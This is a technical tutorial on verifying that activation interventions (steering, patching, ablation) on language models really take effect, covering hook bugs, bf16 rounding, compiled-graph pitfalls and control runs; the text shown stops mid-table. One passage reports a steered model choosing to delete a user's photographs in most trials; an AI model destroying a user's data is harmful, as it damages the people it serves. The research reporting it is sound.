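# Checking whether an intervention on a language model has any effect: activation tests, logit differences and controls for implementation errors

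## What an intervention does and what "no change" can mean

Interpretability research studies how a neural network arrives at its output, often by experiment. In an intervention, a researcher deliberately changes some of a language model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, while the model is running, and compares the output with that of an unmodified run. If the output differs, the changed activations had some influence on it. A measured difference of zero can mean either that the model is insensitive to the change or that a programming error prevented the change from being applied.

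### From tokens to a chosen answer

The computation that predicts the next piece of text is a forward pass. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, go through it for the decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-like models. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In small models this vector has hundreds of coordinates, and in large ones it can have tens of thousands. The layers then work on it in order. Each layer has an attention block, which collects information from the same and earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Each block adds its result to the vector it received. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*,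 write this in one line. With a for the attention block's contribution and f for the feed-forward block's, the vector after layer ℓ is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as doing no processing of its own. Layers read from it and add to it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

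After the last layer the model normalises the vector. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives the recipe: subtract the mean of the coordinates, divide by their standard deviation, then apply a learned scale and offset. Llama 2 and other recent models use a shorter version, RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Under both versions, doubling the length of the final vector changes nothing, so only its direction matters from here on. A matrix W, the unembedding, turns the normalised vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, the logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p that sum to one:

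z = W · norm(h_final)

p(token) = exp(z_token) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the token with the highest logit, appends it to the text and begins the next pass. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities.

### Where a hook sits and what it writes

Researchers reach the residual stream in the middle of a pass by attaching a hook to one of the model's modules, such as a layer. A hook is a function that runs when the module runs and can read or change its output. The documentation page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* describes how hooks work in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. After the module has computed its output, PyTorch calls the hook with the module, the input and the output. If the hook returns a value,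 that value replaces the output; otherwise, the output goes on to the next module unchanged. A layer's output is a tensor, an array of numbers, with one vector for each position in each text that the model is processing.

Steering adds a fixed direction v, multiplied by a strength α, to some of these vectors:

h′ = h + αv

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced one way to obtain v, which is to run two prompts that differ in a property, such as love and hate, and subtract one prompt's activations from the other's. Papers differ in where and when they add v. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds it to the output of layer 13 at every step of generation, while *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) adds it at three layers at once and at every position. This choice affects what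 a null result can mean. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains that an edit to the prompt alone can affect the generated text only because later positions attend to the edited ones, whereas continued steering also changes the generated positions directly.

Activation patching replaces h with an activation from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting selected activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change.

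Ablation removes information. The hook can replace the activation with zeros or with the average activation over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled because zero is not a special value for the model. The hook can also remove only the component of h along a unit vector v, h′ = h − (h · v)v. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of vision models, subtracts this component only where h · v is positive, so a hook that works correctly leaves h unchanged when h · v is zero or negative.

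### A running example

Suppose a 32-layer model answers a question with the token A or B, using greedy decoding. A hook adds αv to the output of layer 16 at the last position of the prompt. Without the edit, the logits are 12.00 for A and 11.25 for B, so the logit gap (A minus B) is 0.75 and A has 68 per cent of the two answers' combined probability. With the edit, the logits are 11.75 and 11.50, so the gap shrinks to 0.25 and A's share to 56 per cent. The answer is still A, so a researcher who recorded only the answers would report that the intervention did nothing.

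### Seven states behind an unchanged result

A real change can go unseen in other ways too, at earlier and later steps between the code and the conclusion. The table lists them in causal order.

| State | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The intervention code did not run | Count the hook's calls; make a liveness check, one deliberately huge edit that should wreck the output |
| The code ran on the wrong tensor, layer or position | Save the activations of both runs at the intended place and subtract; the difference should be αv there and zero at the other positions of that layer |
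| Rounding erased the edit | Make the same subtraction on the values as the model stores them after the addition |
| Activations changed, logits did not | Subtract the full sets of logits and compare the result with the noise floor, the difference between runs that should be identical |
| Logits changed, the chosen token did not | Record the logit gap in both runs |
| The text changed, the measured outcome did not | Compare the texts, and count improved and worsened cases separately |
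| The outcome moved by less than the experiment can detect | Put a confidence interval on the change; run a positive control, an intervention already known to work, through the same code |

In the first three states, the model never received the intended edit, so we can't conclude anything about the model from the result. Software can cause these states in many ways. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models fast, stores the hidden state and the residual as two separate tensors. The hook in *VERS* (2026) therefore edits their sum, which is the full residual stream, but a hook written for a different program could easily edit one tensor as if it were the full stream. Rounding can also remove an edit even when the code is correct. The 16-bit format bf16 can represent numbers between 8 and 16 only in steps of 1/16, so adding 0.02 to a coordinate of 10.0 leaves it at 10.0. The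 whole edit disappears only if this happens in every coordinate, so losing part of it is more likely.

An edit can also be applied correctly and still not change the output. Let g be the gradient of the logit gap with respect to the residual stream at the place where the edit is made. A small edit αv then changes the gap by roughly α(g · v). If v is orthogonal to g, the gap does not change to first order, and such vectors span all but one of the stream's dimensions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related argument that so many directions leave the model's outputs as a whole unaffected that geometrically very different steering vectors can have equivalent effects on behaviour. An unchanged logit gap is therefore evidence about one direction at one place, and only weak evidence about whether the layer matters.

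Other parts of the network can also mask the effect of an edit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe circuits in which either of two components is enough to produce the answer, so corrupting one has no effect on the output. They also discuss backup attention heads, which take over when a researcher disables the usual one. This compensation tends to be incomplete. In one case they cite, it made up for about 70% of the lost contribution to the logits, so a sufficiently precise measurement could still detect the remaining 30%.

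An intervention can also have no effect because the edit is too weak. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports trying to stop Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from stating that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. The steering vectors were the differences in eight neurons' activations between correct and incorrect runs, and most of these neurons had nearly the same activation in both. The paper gives a difference of 0.064 for the one neuron with a "meaningful" vector and 0.113 for another, which it calls too small to be effective. Steering failed at every strength up to 10, and the paper took this as strong evidence that the faulty and correct computations are irremediably entangled. That inference does not hold, because such a small edit would have failed whether or not they were entangled.

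In the running example, the intervention changes the logits but not the token, because the token changes only when the logits cross a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that accuracy and rank can make important components look irrelevant for this reason, and they prefer continuous measures for exploratory work. The opposite mistake is to count every changed token as a success. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separately counts all changes in the model's top action and changes to the action that the intervention was meant to produce.

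When a model generates more than one token, an intervention can change the text a great deal without changing the outcome under study. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a "pain" direction to the residual stream of three open models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, named the injected pain in none of 2,880 steered trials. That count alone can't rule out an inactive hook. Under the same direction, however, the model chose to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in 80 to 83 per cent of trials, compared with 16 to 29 per cent under a sadness direction. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, also distinguished pain from sadness almost perfectly at the position where the report began. The intervention was therefore active and affected the model's behaviour, so the null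 result is a finding about self-report.

An intervention can also change individual outcomes without changing the mean score. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), stronger interventions often changed more outcomes, some for the better and some for the worse. A model may also go off topic under steering and then correct itself partway through its answer, which a grader who looked only at the end could miss. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined such cases. During the off-topic stretch, internal features associated with self-correction were 4.4 times as active as in ordinary answers, and they were still 2.1 times as active after the text had returned to the subject.

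The last state depends on sample size and on what the task allows. Ferrara compared reports made with the direction re-applied against reports based on the altered text alone, in sets of 120 trials. In nearly every set, there was no trial in which the first report named the injected emotion correctly and the second did not. Zero out of 120 is still consistent with a true rate of up to 2.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Researchers have to decide in advance whether 2.5 per cent is small enough to ignore, which is the idea behind equivalence testing. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which introduced the protocol that Ferrara used, says its own tightly estimated, near-zero detection result establishes "neither exact absence nor positive detection".

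More trials do not help if the outcome hardly ever varies. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used a probe to decide which branches of a model's computation should continue, but the branches so rarely ended differently that the test was uninformative. A positive control would reveal this problem, but researchers do not always have one. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* notes that no steering direction known to work was available for its model.

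### Bugs that produce effects

Errors in the code can create a difference as well as hide one, and researchers who hoped for a difference have less reason to look for the error. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, edited models that ask users needless clarifying questions. Their checks and audits caught five bugs in the experimental code, two of which, by their account, would have produced a spurious conclusion. In one, the program did not stop when the model OLMo-3 ended its turn, so the reply "ACTION: d1" became "ACTION: d1user" and the scoring code misread it. This made the unedited model look worse than it was, and every edit look better by comparison. They found the bug because they required the evaluation code to first reproduce the unedited model's earlier behaviour. They disclose that the error had favoured their own method.

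A leftover hook that is still attached during the baseline run applies the same edit to both runs, so the difference between them disappears. If it is still attached when the researcher tests a second vector, the first vector's effect is attributed to the second. *Four Bridges* (2026) serves steered and unsteered versions of a model from a single process and handles requests one at a time to avoid these errors.

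An intervention can appear to have an effect it doesn't have even when the code is correct. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) asked steered models whether they had detected an injected thought and measured how far the logit of "Yes" rose relative to "No". To check whether steering favoured "Yes" in general, it then applied the same steering to questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. After allowing for this general shift, the average signal was −0.006 ± 0.033 logits, indistinguishable from zero.

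The running example is open to a similar doubt. Its logit gap fell from 0.75 to 0.25, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that damaging the model tends to push its predictions towards uniform, which would also shrink the gap. To distinguish damage from the intended effect, the researcher needs a matched null, a vector built and applied in the same way but without the information under test. It also helps to compare the size of the edit with activation changes that occur naturally. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) repeats its steering at the size of the change that a correct prompt produces.

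The easiest way to guard against a false effect is the zero-strength check, which runs the full intervention code with α = 0 and confirms that it reproduces the unedited run. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) did this before any analysis and obtained logits identical to the last bit. The equivalent for patching is to replace an activation with itself. *RouteVerify* (2026) uses such self-patches and treats a failure as grounds for discarding the corresponding results. It also cautions that a self-patch that changes nothing shows that the code is sound but is no evidence that the patched site has no causal role.

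## How an edit can silently fail to be applied

Code that never applies any edit passes the zero-strength check, because it reproduces the unedited run at every strength. Most of the failures in this section use operations that Python and PyTorch allow, so they raise no error, and the model still produces fluent text. Some leave a difference of exactly zero between the edited and baseline runs. Others apply the edit to only one prompt in eight, at a fraction of the intended strength, or to the baseline as well, and the resulting numbers are easy to mistake for a small real effect.

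### What PyTorch does with the hook's result

Suppose a hook on layer 16 consists of one line, `h = output + alpha * v`. The line creates a new tensor, but the hook doesn't return it, so PyTorch keeps the original output and the logits match the baseline. `output = output + alpha * v` fails too, because it only reassigns the name `output` inside the hook. `output += alpha * v` works without a return statement because it changes the original tensor in place, and the next layer reads that tensor.

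An edit can also fail because the hook changes the module's input instead of its output. According to PyTorch's documentation, a forward hook can change the input in place, but this doesn't affect the module's computation, which has already finished. If the hook is on a whole transformer layer, the edit is lost because the next layer reads the output. If the hook is on a module inside a layer, the edit can still take effect, but in the wrong place. For example, the Llama code in Hugging Face's transformers library, which most researchers use to load open models, uses the same incoming vectors as the residual and as the input to the first normalisation module. A hook that edits that module's input in place therefore changes the residual too. That layer's attention block runs without the edit, which enters the residual stream only afterwards.

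The input PyTorch passes to the hook contains only positional arguments. In vLLM's Llama code, each layer passes the hidden states to its attention block by keyword, so a hook on that block receives an empty input. Asking for the first element raises an error, but a loop over the elements runs zero times without one. PyTorch also runs hooks only when the program calls the module itself, as in `layer(x)`, so code that calls `layer.forward(x)` directly skips them.

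### A library update that changed the meaning of `output[0]`

Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that since version 4.54 of transformers, Qwen and Llama layers have returned a tensor instead of a tuple, and that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The version came out on 25 July 2025, according to overctrl's *release notes* (2025). The change is not among the six breaking changes listed in *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, a copy of Hugging Face's own notes. Elsewhere, the notes describe moving the handling of optional outputs, such as hidden states, out of the models' forward code, which probably caused the change.

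For a batch of eight 40-token prompts in a model with 4,096 coordinates, the layer's hidden states form a tensor H of shape (8, 40, 4096). Before the update, the layer returned a tuple with H as its first element, so hooks commonly began with `h = output[0]`. Since the update, `output` is H itself, and `output[0]` selects along its first dimension, giving only the first prompt, with shape (40, 4096). This is a view that shares memory with H, so editing it in place still changes the model's hidden states. The final effect depends on the rest of the hook.

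| Line after `h = output[0]` | Before 4.54 | From 4.54 |
|---|---|---|
| `h += alpha * v` | Steers all positions of all eight prompts | Steers all positions of the first prompt only |
| `h[:, -1] = 0` | Zeroes the last position of all eight prompts | Zeroes the last coordinate at every position of the first prompt |
| `h[:, -1, :] += alpha * v` | Steers the last position of all eight prompts | Stops with an error, because `h` has only two dimensions |
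| `return (h + alpha * v,)` | Steers all positions of all eight prompts | Stops with an error in the next layer, which receives a tuple |

An error that crashes the hook is easier to notice than one that lets it run. The line in the first row steers only 50 questions in an experiment that runs 400 in batches of eight. If the edit lowers the logit gap by 0.5 on each question it reaches, the average over all 400 falls by only 0.0625. That looks like a weak effect, or like no effect if the researcher reports the share of changed answers.

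If a hook edits only the first prompt in each batch, a trial run with a single prompt does not reveal the problem, because that prompt is the whole batch. The steering works as intended until the researcher raises the batch size to save time, and then it misses most of the data. Hooks that only read activations can have the same fault. With a batch size of eight, they save the vectors for the first prompt and drop those for the other seven, so a steering vector averaged from these records uses only an eighth of the data.

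Dumas's library, nnterp, lets researchers access a layer's output the same way whatever form the layer returns, and it checks shapes and interventions whenever it loads a model. Dumas says these checks caught the change on the first day, but he calls them sanity checks rather than guarantees of correctness.

### Compiled models and recorded GPU work

PyTorch normally runs a model operation by operation, but `torch.compile` traces the model, builds faster code from the trace and reuses that code. According to *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023), the compiler once ignored hooks but now traces them together with the module. A hook should therefore work if the researcher attaches it before calling `torch.compile` and does not change or remove it afterwards.

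Adding or removing a hook after PyTorch has compiled a model may have no effect. Compiled code can include guards, which are quick checks that the conditions at the time of tracing still hold, and PyTorch recompiles when a guard fails. To save time, a setting called `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards`, which is on by default, leaves out the guards for hooks. If a researcher then attaches a hook to the compiled model, PyTorch may keep using the old code, without the edit. If the researcher removes a hook, the "unedited" baseline may still contain the edit. Turning the setting off makes PyTorch respond to both changes, but the model runs somewhat slower.

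The CPU ordinarily launches each kernel, a small program for the GPU, separately. A CUDA graph instead records a series of kernels once and then launches them as a unit. PyTorch's *CUDAGraph Trees* (2023) explains that a replay runs only the kernels, with the same arguments and memory addresses as in the recording, although the numbers stored at those addresses may change. The PyTorch compiler's `reduce-overhead` mode uses CUDA graphs. It warms up on the first call, records on the second and replays after that, so a test that makes only one call never reaches a replay.

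A hook is Python code, so it does not run during a CUDA graph replay. If the hook was active during the recording, the graph includes the GPU operations it launched, and each replay still adds αv. If the researcher attaches the hook after the recording, replays do not add αv. NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide *Numerical Errors* lists hooks that do not fire among the silent failures. NVIDIA's *Quick Checklist* states that with PyTorch's `make_graphed_callables`, only hooks on the top-level module fire. A hook on layer 16 therefore does not fire if the researcher passes the whole model to that function.

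In one example from NVIDIA's guide, a function raises 2 to the power i, where i is an ordinary Python number. The program records the graph at i = 3, then returns 8 again for i = 4 and i = 5 instead of 16 and 32. A steering strength stored in an ordinary Python variable behaves the same way. Someone who records at strength 2 and then tries 4, 8 and 16 gets the same output four times, which looks like an effect that has levelled off. If the recording happens during an initial zero-strength check, every later run also has strength zero.

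Another of the programs makes a new tensor at each step, but the graph keeps reading from the address of an old one. Loading a second steering vector into a new tensor would therefore leave the graph still applying the first. If PyTorch has since reused that memory, the graph adds whatever numbers are now there. Recording also fixes which branch of a condition runs. NVIDIA's example adds at even steps and subtracts at odd ones, but after a recording at an odd step it always subtracts. In the same way, a line in a hook such as "edit only if steering is on" keeps the branch it took during recording. The remedy is to keep each changing quantity in one permanent GPU tensor and copy new values into it before a replay.

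Under these conditions, a low count of hook calls does not prove that the edit is missing, because a counter written in Python stops rising after the recording even if the recorded addition still runs.

### A residual stream in two parts

vLLM is useful for researchers who generate a lot of text because it is fast. In a demonstration in *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026), steering Phi-3-mini took about 25 seconds with transformers and about 2.7 seconds with their vLLM plug-in. Ko and Chen also note that vLLM does not support activation steering by itself, so researchers add plug-ins or write their own hooks, often by adapting code that worked in transformers.

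In vLLM, such code receives the residual stream in two parts, because the Llama layer returns a tuple. The first element is f, the output of the feed-forward block in the notation used earlier. The second is r, the stream as it entered the layer plus the attention block's contribution. The full stream is h = f + r, and vLLM computes this sum only inside the next layer's normalisation step. An adapted hook that takes `output[0]` therefore runs without an error but edits f instead of h. A hook that first checks whether the output is a tuple, so that it works both before and after the transformers update, also selects the wrong tensor here.

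| Edit meant for h but applied to f | Stream that the next layer receives |
|---|---|
| Add αv | h + αv, as intended |
| Remove the component along a unit vector v | h − (f · v)v, so the part of the component that lies in r remains |
| Replace with zeros | r, so only the feed-forward block's contribution is gone |
| Replace with the full stream h\* from another run | h\* + r |
| Replace with the f\* that the same hook saved in another run | f\* + r, a patch of the feed-forward block alone |

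Plain steering still works because adding αv to either tensor changes their sum by the same amount, although a hook that adds αv to both doubles the strength. This makes the mistake harder to find, because a researcher who has seen steering work in vLLM will tend to trust the same hook for ablation. In ablation, the hook may remove only a small part of the component, which makes it look as if the component hardly matters.

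Steering can also be too weak if its strength should scale with the length of the residual stream but the hook measures the wrong vector. *VERS* adds α‖h‖N, where N is a unit vector and ‖h‖ is the length of the current residual stream, which averages about 900 at the steered layer. If the hook instead used the length of a different vector f, and that length were 90, the edit would have a tenth of the intended strength.

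vLLM also strings the tokens of all current requests together along one dimension, instead of keeping one row per prompt. There, "the last position" is the last token of whichever request happens to come last in the batch.

### The right tensor at the wrong position

When a model generates text, it first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called the prefill, and caches the keys and values, the vectors through which later positions attend to earlier ones. Each later pass, called a decoding step, processes only the newest token and reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from the cache. With a 40-token prompt, a hook therefore receives 40 positions during the prefill and one position in each decoding step.

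During decoding with a cache, position indices inside a hook no longer match positions in the full sequence. Suppose the prompt has 30 tokens and the researcher wants to steer the generated tokens at positions 40 to 49 with `h[:, 40:50] += alpha * v`. The prefill has only 30 positions and each decoding step has one. A slice beyond the end of a tensor is empty, so the edit never happens, although the same line works with the cache turned off. A hook that edits position 0 is applied too often. It changes the first token of the prompt, as intended, and then every generated token, because each of them is position 0 of its own pass.

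A hook that runs only during the decoding steps can't change the first generated token, because that token comes from the logits at the end of the prefill. Researchers often restrict hooks this way to steer only the model's own text. In the running example, the answer is the single token A or B, so such a hook would leave every logit unchanged, and a benchmark of one-word answers would give exactly the baseline score.

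Other hooks look for a particular token, so they can fail to act if the tokeniser merges that token with another. *VERS* steers at paragraph breaks. In Qwen3, the punctuation at the end of a paragraph usually merges with the blank line into one token, as it did at 295 of 297 breaks in an earlier check for *VERS*. A hook that looked for a token containing only line breaks would have fired at just two of them. *VERS* instead accepts any token whose text contains at least two newline characters. Its policy for the smallest model also waits until the 256th generated token, so reasoning that ends sooner is never edited. An average over all questions mixes these cases with the steered ones.

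Padding can also put an edit at the wrong position. Programs that batch prompts of different lengths add padding tokens to the shorter ones. Suppose a 40-token prompt shares a batch with a 50-token prompt. With padding on the right, `h[:, -1]` is the last real token of the longer prompt but the tenth padding token of the shorter one. Earlier positions cannot attend to later ones, so an edit there cannot affect the logits at the shorter prompt's last real token. With padding on the left, the last position is correct for both prompts, but the shorter prompt's tokens all move ten positions later. A hook set to edit position 12 of that prompt therefore edits the token originally at position 2. A trial with one prompt has no padding, so, as with the tuple, it does not reveal the error.

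Cached keys and values from one run can also affect the next. vLLM can reuse them when a new request begins with text it has already processed. If the baseline runs first, the steered run may reuse the baseline's keys and values for most of the prompt, and the hook never edits those positions. In the reverse order, the baseline may reuse the steered run's edited keys and values.

### Attention weights that the model does not use

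Some interventions edit the attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. In many implementations, the attention module returns these weights along with its output. Editing the returned weights doesn't change the forward pass, because the module has already used the original weights to compute its output. But any later plot of the returned weights will show the edit, which could easily persuade a researcher that it worked.

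An edit to the attention weights must happen after the model computes them and before it uses them. Eager attention, the plain implementation, stores the full table of weights as a tensor at that point. Faster implementations such as Flash Attention process the table in blocks and never store all of it, so there is nothing to edit. Dumas therefore requires nnterp users to request the weights explicitly and switch to the slower eager code. Even then, the method depends on a variable name in Hugging Face's source code, and a new release that renames the variable can break it. If a hook skips the edit whenever it finds no weights, it will run to completion under Flash Attention without changing anything.

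### An edited baseline

Registering a PyTorch hook returns a handle, and the hook stays attached until the code calls `handle.remove()`. If an error interrupts the code between these two steps, the hook remains. In a notebook, rerunning the cell that registers the hook attaches a second copy and overwrites the variable that held the first handle, but the first copy stays attached.

If one leftover hook were active in the baseline run, the running example would give a logit gap of 0.25 in both runs and a change of exactly zero. In a loop that attaches a new hook for each question and never removes any, the edits add up. At the hundredth question, the baseline run contains 99αv and the edited run contains 100αv. The runs still differ by αv, so the logits change, but both runs come from a heavily damaged model. A decline in baseline accuracy during the experiment is a sign of this error.

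Removing a component leaves no such sign. Once a hook has set the component along v to zero, removing that component again changes nothing apart from rounding. A real difference appears on the first question and on none of the later ones.

Reloading the model usually clears old hooks, because they belong to the model's modules. It does not clear hooks registered with `register_module_forward_hook`, which apply to every module in the program, including those of a newly loaded model. PyTorch provides these hooks only for debugging and profiling. Some researchers replace a layer's forward function with their own instead of using hooks. This leaves them with no handle for removing the change, and running the set-up code twice wraps the first replacement in a second.

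### Edits that round away

The gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers doubles at each power of two, from 1/128 between 1 and 2 to 2 between 256 and 512. The next bf16 number after 256 is therefore 258, so 256 + 0.5 rounds to 256. The sum 256 + 1 is exactly halfway between the two, and under the usual rule a tie rounds to the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero, which is again 256. Adding 1.5 gives 258, an increase of 2.

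More generally, an edit to a coordinate in bf16 disappears if it is smaller than half the gap between adjacent representable values. This threshold is between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of the coordinate's size. fp16 has three more bits of precision than bf16 but a smaller range. Between 256 and 512, adjacent values are 0.25 apart in fp16 and about 0.00003 apart in fp32, so both formats can represent 256.5.

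How much of an edit survives rounding depends on the size of each coordinate. An edit of length 0.32 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates should add 0.005 to each. After rounding, coordinates larger than 2 don't change, those between 1 and 2 increase by 0.0078, which is over 50% more than intended, and those between 0.5 and 1 increase by 0.0039. The applied edit therefore misses the largest coordinates and points in a somewhat different direction from v. Dividing a given strength among several layers makes each addition smaller, so rounding removes more of it.

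If the residual stream is in bf16, a small edit can be lost to rounding even when v is stored in fp32, because an in-place addition converts the sum back to bf16 without a warning. When a researcher tries a series of strengths, the effect may then be exactly zero at the weakest ones and appear abruptly at higher ones. The researcher could easily mistake this rounding error for robustness to small perturbations.

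### A case of identical benchmark results

Several of these causes could explain the result in a Hugging Face forum post, *Dual-Phase Softmax Steering on Llama-2 Residual Stream Yields Identical POPE Results*. The poster was steering LLaVA-1.5-7b, which answers questions about images and uses Llama 2 as its language model. At layers 10 to 27, the code estimated the share of the last token's attention that went to the image. If the share was below a target τ, the code added a vector to the residual stream to raise it. The poster tested this on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. With τ at 0.5 and the strength α at 1 or 4, the answers were identical to the baseline's.

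According to one reply, either the edit was not reaching the forward pass or it was changing attention in a way that did not affect the answer. The reply listed possible causes for the first explanation, which it called more likely because the outputs were exactly identical. The code left out the attention mask and the fp32 arithmetic that the model uses in its own attention. The code also assumed that the image always occupied positions 1 to 576, although the prompt puts "USER:" before the image, and it might have been reading the cache in the wrong format.

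The evidence in the thread that the edit was never applied is weaker than the reply suggests. The posted program recorded only whether each model answer contained "yes", so the logits could have changed on every question without changing any recorded result. A wrong mask or a misplaced image span would make the code add a poorly chosen vector, which should still change the logits.

The posted code does contain ways to add nothing. It skips the edit without a message if it finds no stored keys, if the image span is empty or if the attention share already exceeds τ. It also contains a cap that the reply does not discuss. To raise the share by τ − s, where s is its current value and g its gradient with respect to the stream, the method needs to add

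θ = (τ − s) / ‖g‖² · g

The code caps the factor in front of g at 0.5. Suppose the missing share is 0.1 and the gradient has length 0.01. The factor should then be 1,000 and the edit should have length 10, but the cap reduces that length to 0.005, or about 0.00008 per coordinate. The model ran in fp16, where adding a number that small doesn't change any coordinate larger than 0.25. The cap would also explain why raising τ made no difference, since the edit doesn't depend on τ once the factor is capped. This is a conjecture, because the thread doesn't give gradient sizes. Printing the length of the edit would have settled it.

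The poster replied that the answer had helped "pinpoint exactly what was happening in our pipeline", then asked whether to steer before or after the layer's normalisation. Nobody in the thread stated the cause or reported the logits.

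## Checking the edit at the activations

In the POPE case, saved activations would have shown whether the steering code changed the residual stream. A researcher saves the residual stream activations with and without the edit and subtracts one set from the other. The difference shows where the edit entered the model, how large it was and whether it reached the later layers. This check takes a few short runs on a handful of prompts and doesn't require a benchmark.

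### Four runs of the same text

The procedure uses four forward passes over the same text: a baseline before attaching the hook, a run at strength zero, a run at the intended strength and a second baseline after removing the hook. In the sketch below, `run` makes one pass without a cache and returns copies of the stream at the input to each layer, then at the input to the final normalisation.

```
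calls = []

def edit(module, args, output):
    is_tuple = isinstance(output, tuple)
    h = output[0] if is_tuple else output
    calls.append((h.shape, h.dtype, pos))
    h = h.clone()
    h[:, pos] += alpha * v
    return (h, *output[1:]) if is_tuple else h

base = run(text)                 # no hook attached yet
handle = layers[16].register_forward_hook(edit)
alpha = 0
zero = run(text)
alpha = 8
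edited = run(text)
handle.remove()
again = run(text)

diff = [e.float() - b.float() for e, b in zip(edited, base)]
```

The code counts layers from 0, so entry 17 of each list is the output of `layers[16]`. In a 32-layer model, a working edit gives these results:

- `calls` has two entries, one for each run with the hook attached.
- `zero` and `again` are identical to `base`.
- Entries 0 to 16 of `diff` contain only zeros, because the model computes them before it reaches the edit.
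- Entry 17 equals αv at position `pos`, within rounding, and zero at every other position.
- Entries 18 to 32 are not all zero, because the later layers have worked on an edited stream.

Recording the input to layer 17 is safer than recording the output of layer 16. PyTorch runs a module's hooks in the order the researcher attached them, so a recording hook attached before the editing hook saves the unedited vector. The editing hook's return value doesn't prove that the edit reached layer 17 either, because that layer may read a different tensor.

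`run` has to return copies because some operations, such as a CUDA graph replay, overwrite the previous run's memory. A saved reference to the baseline would then point to the edited run's values, and the difference would be zero even though the edit worked.

Rounding makes the difference at the edited position slightly uneven. Suppose a coordinate is 10.0 in the baseline and αv should add 0.2 to it. Near 10, bf16 numbers are 1/16 apart, so the model stores 10.1875 and the difference is 0.1875. The error in each coordinate should be no more than about half the gap between neighbouring numbers, which is 1/32 here. To summarise thousands of coordinates in one number, the researcher can estimate the strength from the difference d at the edited position:

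estimated α = (d · v) / (v · v)

This should be close to 8 in the example. What remains of d after subtracting 8v should be no larger than rounding explains.

| Finding | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| No difference anywhere and no recorded calls | The hook never ran |
| No difference anywhere but the expected number of calls | The hook did not return the edited tensor, the edit rounded away, or the baseline contains the same edit |
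| Estimated strength of 16 instead of 8 | The researcher attached the hook twice, or it edits both of vLLM's tensors |
| A difference in only the first prompt of a batch | The hook takes `output[0]` from a layer that now returns a tensor |
| The first difference is in entry 16 or 18 | The hook is on the layer before or after the intended one |
| The first difference is one position early or late | The position index is wrong, often because of an extra token at the start |

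Some of these errors appear only in a batch, so the test text should consist of at least two prompts of different lengths.

### What to log at each call

A count of hook calls is useful only if the researcher has worked out the expected count beforehand. In an ordinary transformer, a layer's hook runs once per forward pass. Generating 50 tokens from a 40-token prompt with a cache takes 50 passes, so the log should contain one call with 40 positions and 49 calls with one position each.

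Looped models run the same layers several times per token. Ouro-RLTT, the model that Kirin studied, runs its 48 layers four times, so a hook on layer 24 runs four times in each pass. An edit meant for the first loop must apply only in the first of those calls. It can still change the activations of lower-numbered layers, because they run again in the second loop. The difference between the edited and unedited runs should be zero for every activation computed before the edit, whatever its layer number.

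It also helps to log the text of the edited token along with its index. If the token should contain a paragraph break, the researcher can check that by reading the text, but it is hard to check from a position such as 1,851. In *VERS*, which steers only at paragraph breaks, audits of the edited sites confirmed that the additions happened at eligible tokens.

The last run shows whether the hook is gone. Leftover hooks are a particular concern in TransformerLens, an interpretability library with its own functions for attaching hooks. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, hooks that a researcher adds outside `run_with_hooks` or `model.hooks(...)` stay attached until a call to `remove_all_hook_fns()`. That call removes permanent hooks only if it includes `including_permanent=True`. If a hook from an earlier experiment was active throughout, the two baselines can match even though both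 contain its edit. The first baseline should therefore come from a freshly started program.

### Zeros that causal attention requires

Attention at position t reads only positions 0 to t, and everything else in a layer works on one position at a time. If h(ℓ, t) is the stream at position t after ℓ layers, then

h(ℓ, t) = F(h(ℓ−1, 0), …, h(ℓ−1, t))

where F differs from layer to layer. Suppose an edit changes the stream only at position p. At that depth, every earlier position t is unchanged. One layer later, position t depends only on positions 0 to t, and none of those has changed, so it is unchanged too. The same argument applies at each remaining layer. An edit at position p therefore cannot affect the stream or the logits at any position before p, whatever the model has learned and however large the edit is.

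For an edit to the output of `layers[16]` at position 20 of a 40-token prompt, the differences must form this pattern:

| Stream | Positions 0–19 | Position 20 | Positions 21–39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering layers 0 to 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
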